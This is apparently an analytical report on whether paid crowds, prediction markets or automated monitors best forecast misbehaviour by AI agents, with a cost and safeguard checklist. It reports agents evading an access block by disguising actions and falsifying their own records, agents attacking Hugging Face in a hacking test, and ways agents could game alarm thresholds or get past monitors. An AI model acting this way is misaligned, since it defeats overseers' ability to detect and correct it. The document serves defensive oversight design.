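For staff, direct reports are better than bets because a report can name the fault, and the operator can pay a fixed reward if it turns out to be justified. An operator who also wants a price signal could start a run by giving each engineer 50 No contracts, which pay out if there is no incident. She could sell them but never buy Yes. If she learned of a danger, she could sell her contracts for about $49, which would raise the price of Yes from 2% to 3.3%. She would avoid a loss but could never profit from an incident.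 But while she held the contracts, she would have a reason to hide small incidents, so this idea needs testing before anyone relies on it.

### Tampering with the evidence

Manipulating the evidence used to settle a bet can be easier than changing the event itself. In November 2025, Polymarket was taking bets on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month, to be settled using an online map by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research organisation. According to 404 Media, somebody edited the map on 15 November to show a Russian advance that hadn't happened, the bet paid out, and the advance then disappeared from the map. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* puts the possible profit at up to 33,000%.

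Responsible Statecraft reports that the institute disavowed the edit and removed an employee. This confirms that the edit was made but doesn't show that the employee had bet or taken money. The timing is also uncertain. 404 Media says the map showed the town's capture shortly before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, while the institute dated the edit to the following night, according to NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025).

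The institute had made the map to inform people about the war, not to settle bets. By then Polymarket had nearly 100 open markets on the conflict, with almost $100 million at stake, and the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState also objected to the site's use of its data (Meduza, 2025). Anyone who publishes facts that are used to settle bets can become a target, often without having agreed to that use.

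A weather sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris may have been another target. Polymarket reportedly settled bets on the city's temperature using this sensor alone. Euronews (2026) reports that on 6 April 2026 its reading rose 4°C in 12 minutes and passed 22°C, while other sources showed different figures. One user had bet heavily on a reading above 21°C, when the consensus was 18°C, and made almost €30,000. A second spike followed later that month, and CNN reports that a user won $20,000 on it.

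The case for tampering is strong but circumstantial. NPR (2026) reports that local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause for the anomaly and that the trader then deleted their account. The French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual volume. Online rumours blamed a hairdryer or a lighter, but nobody had established the cause when these reports appeared in April.

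The institute now posts a note on its map while staff are editing. Its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* says that the map counts as the institute's assessment for the day only once a second note marks the changes as final. An operator can likewise wait until staff have closed and copied a log before using it to settle questions.

Settling bets on an average over time also makes manipulation harder. A 12-minute spike of 4°C can decide a bet on the day's highest temperature, but it changes the day's average by only about 0.03°C. Polymarket has adopted time-weighted average prices to settle bets on seven cryptocurrencies (Carter, 2026, *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation*). Averages suit questions about rates, but not questions about a single event, such as whether an agent deleted an email.

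The most useful defence is a second source. A neighbouring weather station would have exposed the spike in Paris, and a mail server's log can expose a false entry in an agent's own record. If the two sources disagree, the judges should investigate before settling the question. Otherwise, anyone who altered one log could hide an incident if the default were No, or invent one if it were Yes.

The agent itself may do the tampering. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own records during the hacking test, even though they had no bet to win. Questions that depend on news reports are also vulnerable to false stories, which Alethea's *Manufactured Odds* (2026) warns can spread faster than official corrections when they are tied to active markets. Alethea sells protection against such stories and so has an interest in the warning, but the advice to settle questions from logs instead of headlines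 is still sound.

### False identities and copied forecasts

Each member of a pool influences the result, so a manipulator can gain influence by joining several times. If 20 honest observers put a risk at 20%, seven fake accounts with estimates of 0% bring the average down to 14.8%, just below an alarm threshold of 15%. The median would stay at 20% until there were about as many fake accounts as honest members. In a market without spending limits, fake accounts give a manipulator no extra influence, since only money moves the price. With the $5 limit suggested above, one person with five accounts could again raise the price from 2% to 20%.

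Someone can also use fake accounts to manufacture a good record. With 32 accounts, they can answer five yes-or-no questions in every possible combination, so one account will get all five right. If the operator then gives that account 16 times the weight of an ordinary member, a forecast of 0% from it on a dangerous run can pull a 20-person average from 20% to 11%. The operator should therefore wait for a long record before giving anyone much extra weight, and cap that weight.

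Checking identities takes considerable effort when money is involved. In February, one payment processor was rejecting over 80% of Polymarket's US deposits as fraudulent, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Tupikova (2026). A private pool of 20 people who have each shown identification and signed a contract is much easier to police than a public site.

Identity checks can also expose honest observers to retribution, which Hanson's chapter on foul play in Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* covers alongside lying, manipulation and sabotage. An observer who keeps predicting trouble for a powerful company's agent may worry that it will hurt her chances of getting her next job. The administrator should know who every observer is but show the agent's owner only account numbers.

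Copying is a less obvious problem. Suppose the first of five observers forecasts a 5% chance of misbehaviour, while the other four privately think it is 20%. If all five give their own opinions, the average is 17%. If three of them copy the first answer to save time, the average falls to 8%, and the close agreement makes this low figure look more reliable than it is. The operator can prevent this by collecting everyone's first forecast before showing anyone the others. The operator can also pay observers according to how much they improve on the existing average, which copying does not do.

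Honest people with a single account may also adjust their forecasts to suit the reward rules. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes a forecaster in the top 1% on one site explaining his answer to a question about an antitrust suit against a technology company. He would get many points soon if the answer was Yes, but No would probably take five years to confirm, and by then he wouldn't care. Questions about incidents create the same incentive, because Yes can be confirmed as soon as an incident happens, but No only when the question period ends. Giving out all rewards on the same date removes this incentive.

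### Agents that see the forecast

Some forecasters may be software. Rasooly and Rozzi note that bots already do a large part of the trading on Manifold, and an operator may not know which model runs a given account. If the same model runs the agent under observation, the forecaster may share the agent's blind spots or have some influence over what the agent does.

An agent that forecasts its own misbehaviour can get a perfect Brier score of 0 by forecasting 0% and behaving, or by forecasting 100% and misbehaving. An agent that honestly reports a 10% risk expects a worse score, 0.09. Rewarding an agent for accurate forecasts about itself therefore rewards predictability, whether or not the agent is safe.

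Letting an agent read the forecast is risky even if the agent never makes one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly looking for information about scoring, so a live estimate of how suspicious they looked would have been an obvious target. An agent that sees a price of 14% and knows the alarm goes off at 15% can wait until the price falls. It can also try different ways of doing something forbidden and keep the one that worries observers least.

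The forecast might instead make the agent more careful, but that can make the forecast wrong. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of causing an incident when it sees a low forecast and a 5% chance when it sees a high one. If observers publish 40%, the risk falls to 5%, and if they publish 5%, it rises to 40%, so either forecast is wrong once the agent has read it.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) analyses forecasts that change the probability they describe. Rules such as the Brier score, which normally reward honesty, can then reward a forecaster for influencing events. In the example above, an observer who says 5% expects a score of 0.36, and one who says 40% expects 0.17 (lower is better), although both forecasts are wrong. Chan also constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in theory. An operator can avoid it more easily by keeping the forecasts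 on a system the agent can't reach and publishing them only after the run.

### A checklist for operators

| Safeguard | How to apply it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Position limits | Let each person spend about $5 a run in a market with *b* at $100. In a pool, cap the weight of any one member. | One well-informed observer can't raise the alarm alone, so she needs a separate way to report what she saw. |
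| Identity checks | Allow one account per verified person. Exclude the agent's owner, staff who can affect the run, known rivals and the model under observation. | Recruitment is slower, and the administrator must protect people's names. |
| Delayed or private prices | Collect first forecasts before showing any others. Keep all forecasts out of the agent's reach until the run ends. | Traders can't correct a price that they can't see, so this suits pools better than markets. |
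| Separate judges | Choose judges who make no forecasts and have no stake in the agent. Give them two records that the agent can't alter. | Observers wait longer for their pay. |
| Capped payments | Keep the most that anyone could gain from an incident below what it would cost them to cause one, including the risk of getting caught. | Observers have less reason to read carefully, so they may need a flat hourly wage as well. |

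The last row is the hardest to apply, because sending an agent a malicious email costs almost nothing. The operator must rely mainly on hiding the agent's address and on the chance of tracing the sender. It should also keep the variable part of observers' pay to a few dollars a run.

The operator can test these safeguards before trusting the alarm by giving a few people $100 each and asking them to try to silence it or set it off on copies of old runs.

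## Comparing the crowd with automated monitors

Before paying people to watch its agents, an operator should ask what software could do instead. Software can read every line of every run, costs far less than people and has no stake in any bets. A crowd is worth paying for only if it catches trouble that the software misses or answers questions that the software can't.

### A monitor that reads everything

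IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how, as of March, OpenAI used one of its own models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to check the coding agents its staff use. After a session ends, the model reads all of it, including the agent's commands, their results and its written reasoning. Within 30 minutes it sorts anything suspicious by type and severity and alerts staff, who investigate. The system covered more than 99.9% of the agents' traffic, and the rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups.

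In five months the monitor scanned tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" message, then tried to disguise its actions and assemble a suspicious program in small, innocent-looking steps. It eventually switched to a permitted method. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but didn't end them.

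It is much less clear what the monitor missed. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged everything that employees reported separately, as well as cases they probably wouldn't have noticed. But employees can only report what they see, so this is an easy standard to meet. The monitor also got a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI says the test was easier than real use in several ways. The company admits it can't yet confidently measure how many incidents the monitor misses in ordinary traffic.

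The monitor gets much of its evidence from the reasoning that agents write down, which training could teach them to disguise. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear sign that this had made their reasoning harder to monitor, though it expects that enough pressure of this kind would. Human observers who read the same reasoning would face the same problem.

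The attack on Hugging Face came four months later, from agents taking a hacking test rather than from the everyday coding work that OpenAI had described. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have given more than a day's warning, but it was judging its own system in hindsight. Staff had also let the tests continue after a simpler security tool raised an alert in June. Monitors and crowds can only help if they watch the right runs and someone acts on their warnings.

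### Forecasting failure from an unfinished run

OpenAI's monitor reviews a session only after it ends. Other researchers have built software that assesses the agent after every step, while there is still time to intervene. Most of this software predicts whether the agent will fail at its task, because test results include thousands of examples of failure and very few of misconduct.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained a forecaster on runs from four collections of tasks, including web browsing, customer service and command-line work. The agents ran on 39 different models. The software works like this:

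- **Tidy the record.** A fixed program turns each step into a short entry listing the action, the tool, the result and so on.
- **Sort the step.** A small neural network assigns the entry to one of 16 or 32 types of event. Nobody defines these types in advance. The network works out during training which groupings help to predict failure.
- **Update the risk.** A second network keeps a running summary of the events so far and revises the probability of failure after each one.
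- **Sound the alarm.** The alarm goes off when the probability passes a threshold, which the researchers set so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger it.

PrefixGuard caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the collection. On average, its first alarm came with 15% to 39% of the run left. Its training data needed only the final result of each run as a label. It takes little compute to run because it doesn't use a language model for scoring.

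Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, tried to detect the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have rescued a failed run. They collected about 2,300 runs by teams of agents working on mathematics, programming and research questions, and trained a small language model to output "continue" or "alarm" after every step. When tested on new runs, it raised false alarms in 2.4% of the successful ones and identified the exact step of the decisive error in 59.5% of the failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general-purpose model, identified the exact step almost as often (54.0%) but raised false alarms in 43.2% of the successful runs.

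The 2.4% figure is probably too favourable. The researchers excluded successful runs that contained an invalid command or a step that strayed from the plan, though both are common in ordinary successful runs. They also planted some of the errors themselves, which may make those errors easier to recognise than natural ones.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro did badly as a forecaster in Huang and colleagues' tests too. Levy and colleagues had a similar result when they asked large models to predict the behaviour of small ones. Clever readers seem to forecast an agent poorly when they haven't practised on it, so a crowd of clever people may also do badly if they start without practice.

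### Hard tasks and bad runs

The usual measure of a failure predictor is AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Published predictors often score between 0.85 and 0.94, which seems high enough for an alarm.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how misleading such a score can be. In their example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each. It succeeds nine times at the easy task and once at the hard one. A predictor that never looks at a run gives every attempt at the easy task a 10% risk and every attempt at the hard task a 90% risk. Ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs:

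| Pair | Number of pairs | Points for the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Failure at the hard task, success at the easy task | 81 | 81 |
| Failure at the easy task, success at the hard task | 1 | 0 |
| Failure and success at the same task (a tie, worth half a point) | 18 | 9 |

The predictor has an AUROC of 0.90, although it cannot predict which attempt at either task will go wrong.

The problem is worse in real collections because they contain hundreds or thousands of tasks. More than 99.93% of the pairs of attempts that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined came from different tasks or different agents. When they compared only attempts by the same agent at the same task, early predictions scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Scores improved as runs went on, rising in one collection from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Scores were lower for better agents. Among 17 models, predictions scored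 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

Another of their comparisons is relevant to what observers should read. A predictor given only the outcomes of the agent's other attempts at the task scored 0.894, while one given only the whole current run scored 0.726. A predictor given both scored 0.923, only 0.029 higher than with the other outcomes alone.

Huang and colleagues didn't test PrefixGuard on unfamiliar tasks or agents, so some of its success may come from recognising hard tasks. Human observers could do the same. An operator should test them on several attempts at the same task, some of which went wrong. Otherwise, the operator can't tell whether observers are noticing problems in the agent's behaviour or only know which tasks are risky.

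#### Why the middle of a run reveals so little

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked agents on long research tasks to state their confidence at every step. By the end, this confidence separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither confidence nor any other sign of uncertainty they tried scored above 0.60. At that point the agents were 77% confident on average, but 31% succeeded.

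The likely reason is that agents keep changing direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one clear change of approach, and the average number of changes was 8.5. Doubts about a line of search are not very informative if the agent is about to abandon it. Confidence became much more informative after the last change. It was also more useful halfway through command-line tasks (0.66 to 0.78), perhaps because commands alter files, which makes it harder for the agent to start over.

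Li and colleagues had a second model read one agent's unfinished records and look for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through a run, the second model scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. This is encouraging for outside observers, but it comes from one agent on one set of questions, and the second model may partly have recognised hard questions. Nobody could run this test live either, because the halfway point is unknown until the run ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a predictor scored 0.63 when they stopped the record at a quarter of its final length, and 0.57 when they stopped it after a similar but fixed number of turns.

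#### Whether outsiders miss the best evidence

A developer can inspect a model's internal activity as well as its words and actions. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tests of internal activity predicted failure from the first round. Predictions from visible behaviour were barely better than chance in that round and became useful only around the third or fourth, by which time over a third of the runs had finished. If this holds generally, outside observers will be slower to predict failure than developers who can run such tests, however carefully they read.

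The evidence that outsiders are handicapped by not seeing an agent's internal activity is mixed. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, early tests of internal activity averaged only about 0.51. Their models and tasks were different, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that internal signals may also reveal mainly how hard a task is. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, found that 31 simple measures of visible behaviour, such as repeated clicks, loops and error messages, worked about as well as internal signals. For GPT-5.2, the visible measures scored 0.742 against 0.738 for internal signals on live websites, and 0.676 against 0.722 on copies of websites. Outsiders may therefore miss little. But a short program can count repeated clicks for almost nothing, so there is no reason to pay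 people to do it.

#### How good is good enough

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also calculated when abandoning runs early to save computing costs is worthwhile. On the collection where they tested this most closely, a predictor needed a same-task score of about 0.84 to 0.93 for it to be worthwhile. The threshold would be different for an alarm meant to prevent harm, because the trade-offs are different.

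The earlier example gives a rough idea. Ten runs in 10,000 contain an incident, a pause costs $200 and each incident caught early saves $50,000. Suppose the operator sets the threshold so that 10% of harmless runs set off the alarm, and the risk scores of harmful and harmless runs follow bell curves of equal width:

| AUROC for incidents | Incidents caught | Damage averted minus cost of pauses |
|---|---|---|
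| 0.55 | 1.3 | −$133,000 |
| 0.68 | 2.7 | −$67,000 |
| 0.85 | 5.7 | $86,000 |

With a stricter threshold that stops only 2% of harmless runs, a forecaster with a score of 0.68 would roughly break even, and one with 0.55 would still lose money. A crowd would have to meet the same standard, with its pay counted as a cost.

### Failure is not misbehaviour

All of these programs predict whether an agent will fail at its task. Huang and colleagues provide a rare count of how often failure and misconduct coincide. They checked 359 runs by customer service agents in a simulated shop against five rules, such as never cancelling an order whose status doesn't allow it:

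| | Broke a rule | No violation found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at the task | 21 | 244 | 265 |
| Failed at the task | 19 | 75 | 94 |

Failed runs broke a rule more often than successful ones (20% against 8%), but more than half of the rule-breaking runs succeeded. A perfect failure predictor would therefore catch only 19 of the 40 runs that broke a rule, and the other 75 of the 94 runs it flagged would have broken none.

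An agent can even succeed by breaking the rules, and the agents in OpenAI's hacking test had a working way to cheat within hours. A forecaster trained on success and failure would learn to label such runs safe. Zhang and colleagues warn that "safe" in their work means only that the agent completed the task without a decisive error.

Misconduct may be easier to predict than failure, because an agent hunting for passwords has to do something visible, or harder, because there are so few examples to learn from. The experiments described here don't show which is true, and their scores shouldn't replace a test on real incidents.

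### What a week of watching costs

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a week, each with a record of 100,000 tokens. The prices in this table are invented, and an operator should replace them with its own:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads every record once | 10,000 × 100,000 tokens at $1 per million | $1,000 |
| 30 people spend two minutes on every run | 10,000 × 30 × 2 minutes at $20 an hour | $200,000 |
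| The model reads everything, and 30 people spend two minutes on each of the 100 most suspicious runs | $1,000 for the model and $2,000 for the people | $3,000 |

The first comparison depends little on exact prices, because the model would still cost half as much as the crowd at 100 times its price. Paying people $30 an hour, as assumed in earlier examples, would raise the cost of their work by half.

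The table also makes the crowd look better than it is. At the reading speed assumed earlier, a person needs about five hours to read 100,000 tokens, so two minutes covers less than 1% of the record. The company would therefore spend $200,000 to get 30 opinions about a summary or a few screens of text.

Live warnings also make the model more expensive to run. If an agent takes 100 steps and the model rereads the record after each one, it reads about 5 million tokens per run, and the weekly bill rises to roughly $50,000. PrefixGuard avoids the rereading by keeping a running summary. A company could also check every step with an equally cheap monitor and use the large model only when that monitor flags possible misbehaviour.

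#### What the selection does to accuracy

Letting the monitor choose the runs changes more than the bill. Suppose ten of the 10,000 runs contain an incident and the monitor's 100 selections include seven of them. Suppose also that the crowd flags 80% of runs with an incident and 20% of those without:

| The crowd sees | Incidents flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 runs | 8 | 1,998 |
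| The 100 selected runs | 5.6 | about 19 |

The selected runs are 70 times as likely to contain an incident as the average run, which removes most of the base-rate problem described earlier. In practice the crowd would probably raise more than 19 false alarms, because harmless runs that a monitor flags are likely to look suspicious to people too.

Under this arrangement, three incidents never reach a human. Reviewing another 100 random runs each week would cost a further $2,000 and find one of the missed incidents about every 33 weeks. Random checks work well when many agents act together, as shown earlier, but they are a slow way to learn what a monitor misses in single runs. It is quicker to plant old runs with known incidents among the new ones and see whether the monitor selects them.

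Such a crowd would probably be affordable, judging by OpenAI's figures. There were about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or roughly 46 a week. At the same wage, having thirty people spend two minutes each on every alert would cost about $920 a week.

### Minutes against seconds

The agent in the 22-minute run described earlier acted about every 13 seconds, so an observer who reads for two minutes before answering is about nine actions behind. Software that scores each step can, in principle, stop the agent before the next one. OpenAI's monitor can't do this yet because it starts after the session ends, but the company hopes shorter delays will eventually let it check actions before agents take them.

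Keeping people ready to answer quickly would use up most of the savings from selection. The 100 selected runs would arrive at unpredictable times, on average one every hour and 40 minutes. Keeping 30 people waiting day and night at $20 an hour would cost about $101,000 a week, almost all of it for idle time. Five people would cost $16,800.

It is cheaper to have the software pause a suspicious run and the crowd review it later, at a fixed time. Pausing all 100 runs would cost $20,000 a week at $200 each. If seven of them would otherwise have caused $50,000 of damage, the pauses save more than they cost even before anyone reviews the runs. The crowd then helps decide which runs may continue, and can take an hour to do so without endangering anybody. This wouldn't work for agents whose tasks can't wait, such as answering live customers. Their operators have to rely on software and on limiting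 what the agents can do.

The crowd is more likely to give an early warning when trouble builds over days. In the roughly 60 hours before the theft of Hugging Face's data, even a crowd that met twice a day would have had four or five chances to object, if it had seen the right records.

### Models as the crowd

If people are too slow and expensive, the crowd could consist of AI models. At the prices above, having 30 models each read all 100 selected records would cost $300 a week, and having them each read all 10,000 records would cost $30,000 a week.

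Alexander reports that AI forecasters already equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. They have been less impressive as traders. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade with real money for 57 days from January. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi. On Polymarket, where they traded for only the last month, they lost 1.1% on average. These losses don't prove that the forecasts were bad, because a trader also has to choose the size of each bet and find a good price. Developers have also released better models since then. Neither the forecasting nor the trading results show how well models forecast misconduct by agents.

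*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) provides some direct evidence about detection. Groups of three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reviewed 50 finished agent runs, half of which contained hidden sabotage. Each model first read the whole run and rated how suspicious it was from 0 to 10. The three then discussed it in a simulated chat room, in messages of about seven words, for up to ten rounds or until they agreed.

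No harmless run got an average rating above 2.7, so discussion had nothing to improve on those runs. On the 25 runs with sabotage, a group's agreed rating was more accurate than the average of its members' first ratings. This suggests that a model that had spotted something could often persuade the others, which can't happen when first ratings are simply averaged. However, the models rated completed runs, half of which contained sabotage, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would detect it in live runs if only one in a thousand contained an incident.

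Discussion didn't help when all three members were copies of the same model. Copies tend to miss the same things, so discussion adds little new information. This probably applies to monitoring too, although the researchers tested copies only on counting discs in a jar and reviewing scientific papers.

The formula for shared errors given earlier shows how much this could matter. Suppose the errors of 30 copies have a correlation of 0.8, while those of three models from different companies have a correlation of 0.4. If each model is equally accurate alone, averaging the 30 copies reduces the expected squared error by about 19%, and averaging the three different models reduces it by 40%. (The correlations are invented. An operator can measure the real ones on old runs.)

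Averages also don't protect against deliberate deception. If an agent finds wording that gets past one copy of a monitor, the same wording will get past every other copy. If the agent and the monitor are the same model, the monitor might even hide the agent's misbehaviour. OpenAI says it has several monitors, including older models, read each run, which guards against some of this. Models from another company would be a stronger safeguard, though companies train their models on much of the same text, and nobody knows how many weaknesses those models share.

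### What people may add

The most obvious advantage outsiders could offer is independence. OpenAI builds the agents, the monitor and the severity scale, and chooses which results to publish. Outsiders with no stake in finishing the hacking tests might have disagreed with the decision to continue after the June alert, and a dated forecast would have recorded their disagreement. But a single outside organisation with access to the same records could also provide this independence by running its own monitor, for about $1,000 a week in the example above. Without that access, a crowd would be no better placed than the organisation.

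People may also notice kinds of trouble that nobody has listed. Software such as PrefixGuard learns from how past runs ended, so it won't learn to detect a new form of misconduct if the runs involving it succeed. People who had read through failed runs wrote the five rules for the simulated shop. Software then checked all 359 runs against those rules and found five successful runs that had broken the stated policy without being caught by the shop's own system. Observers could similarly report whatever strikes them as odd, and the operator could turn the good reports into rules. Their advantage over a language model with broad instructions is unproven, since OpenAI's monitor also found cases that employees hadn't reported.

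Crowds look more promising for questions that cover several weeks. A monitor that reads one session at a time can't show whether next month's agents will behave worse than this month's. An operator could ask a crowd whether reviewers will confirm more than 20 moderate alerts in the four weeks after a new model arrives. Thirty people could spend an hour each on that question for $600, and they could use information from outside the runs, such as what changed in the new model or how similar models behaved elsewhere. AI forecasters can answer the same question, so the operator should ask both and compare their scores.

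When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used forecasts of difficulty to decide which tasks to attempt, agents solved up to 3.5 times as many within the same budget as when they took the tasks in turn. An operator could similarly use forecasts of which kinds of task are dangerous to decide where to deploy its most expensive monitor, or which tasks not to give to agents.

An operator can test fairly cheaply whether a crowd adds anything to automated checks of single runs. It can combine 100 old runs that a monitor flagged as suspicious with some containing incidents that the monitor missed, then give them to a crowd and to a second monitor from a different company. If the crowd catches incidents that both monitors missed, without raising many more false alarms, it is worth paying.
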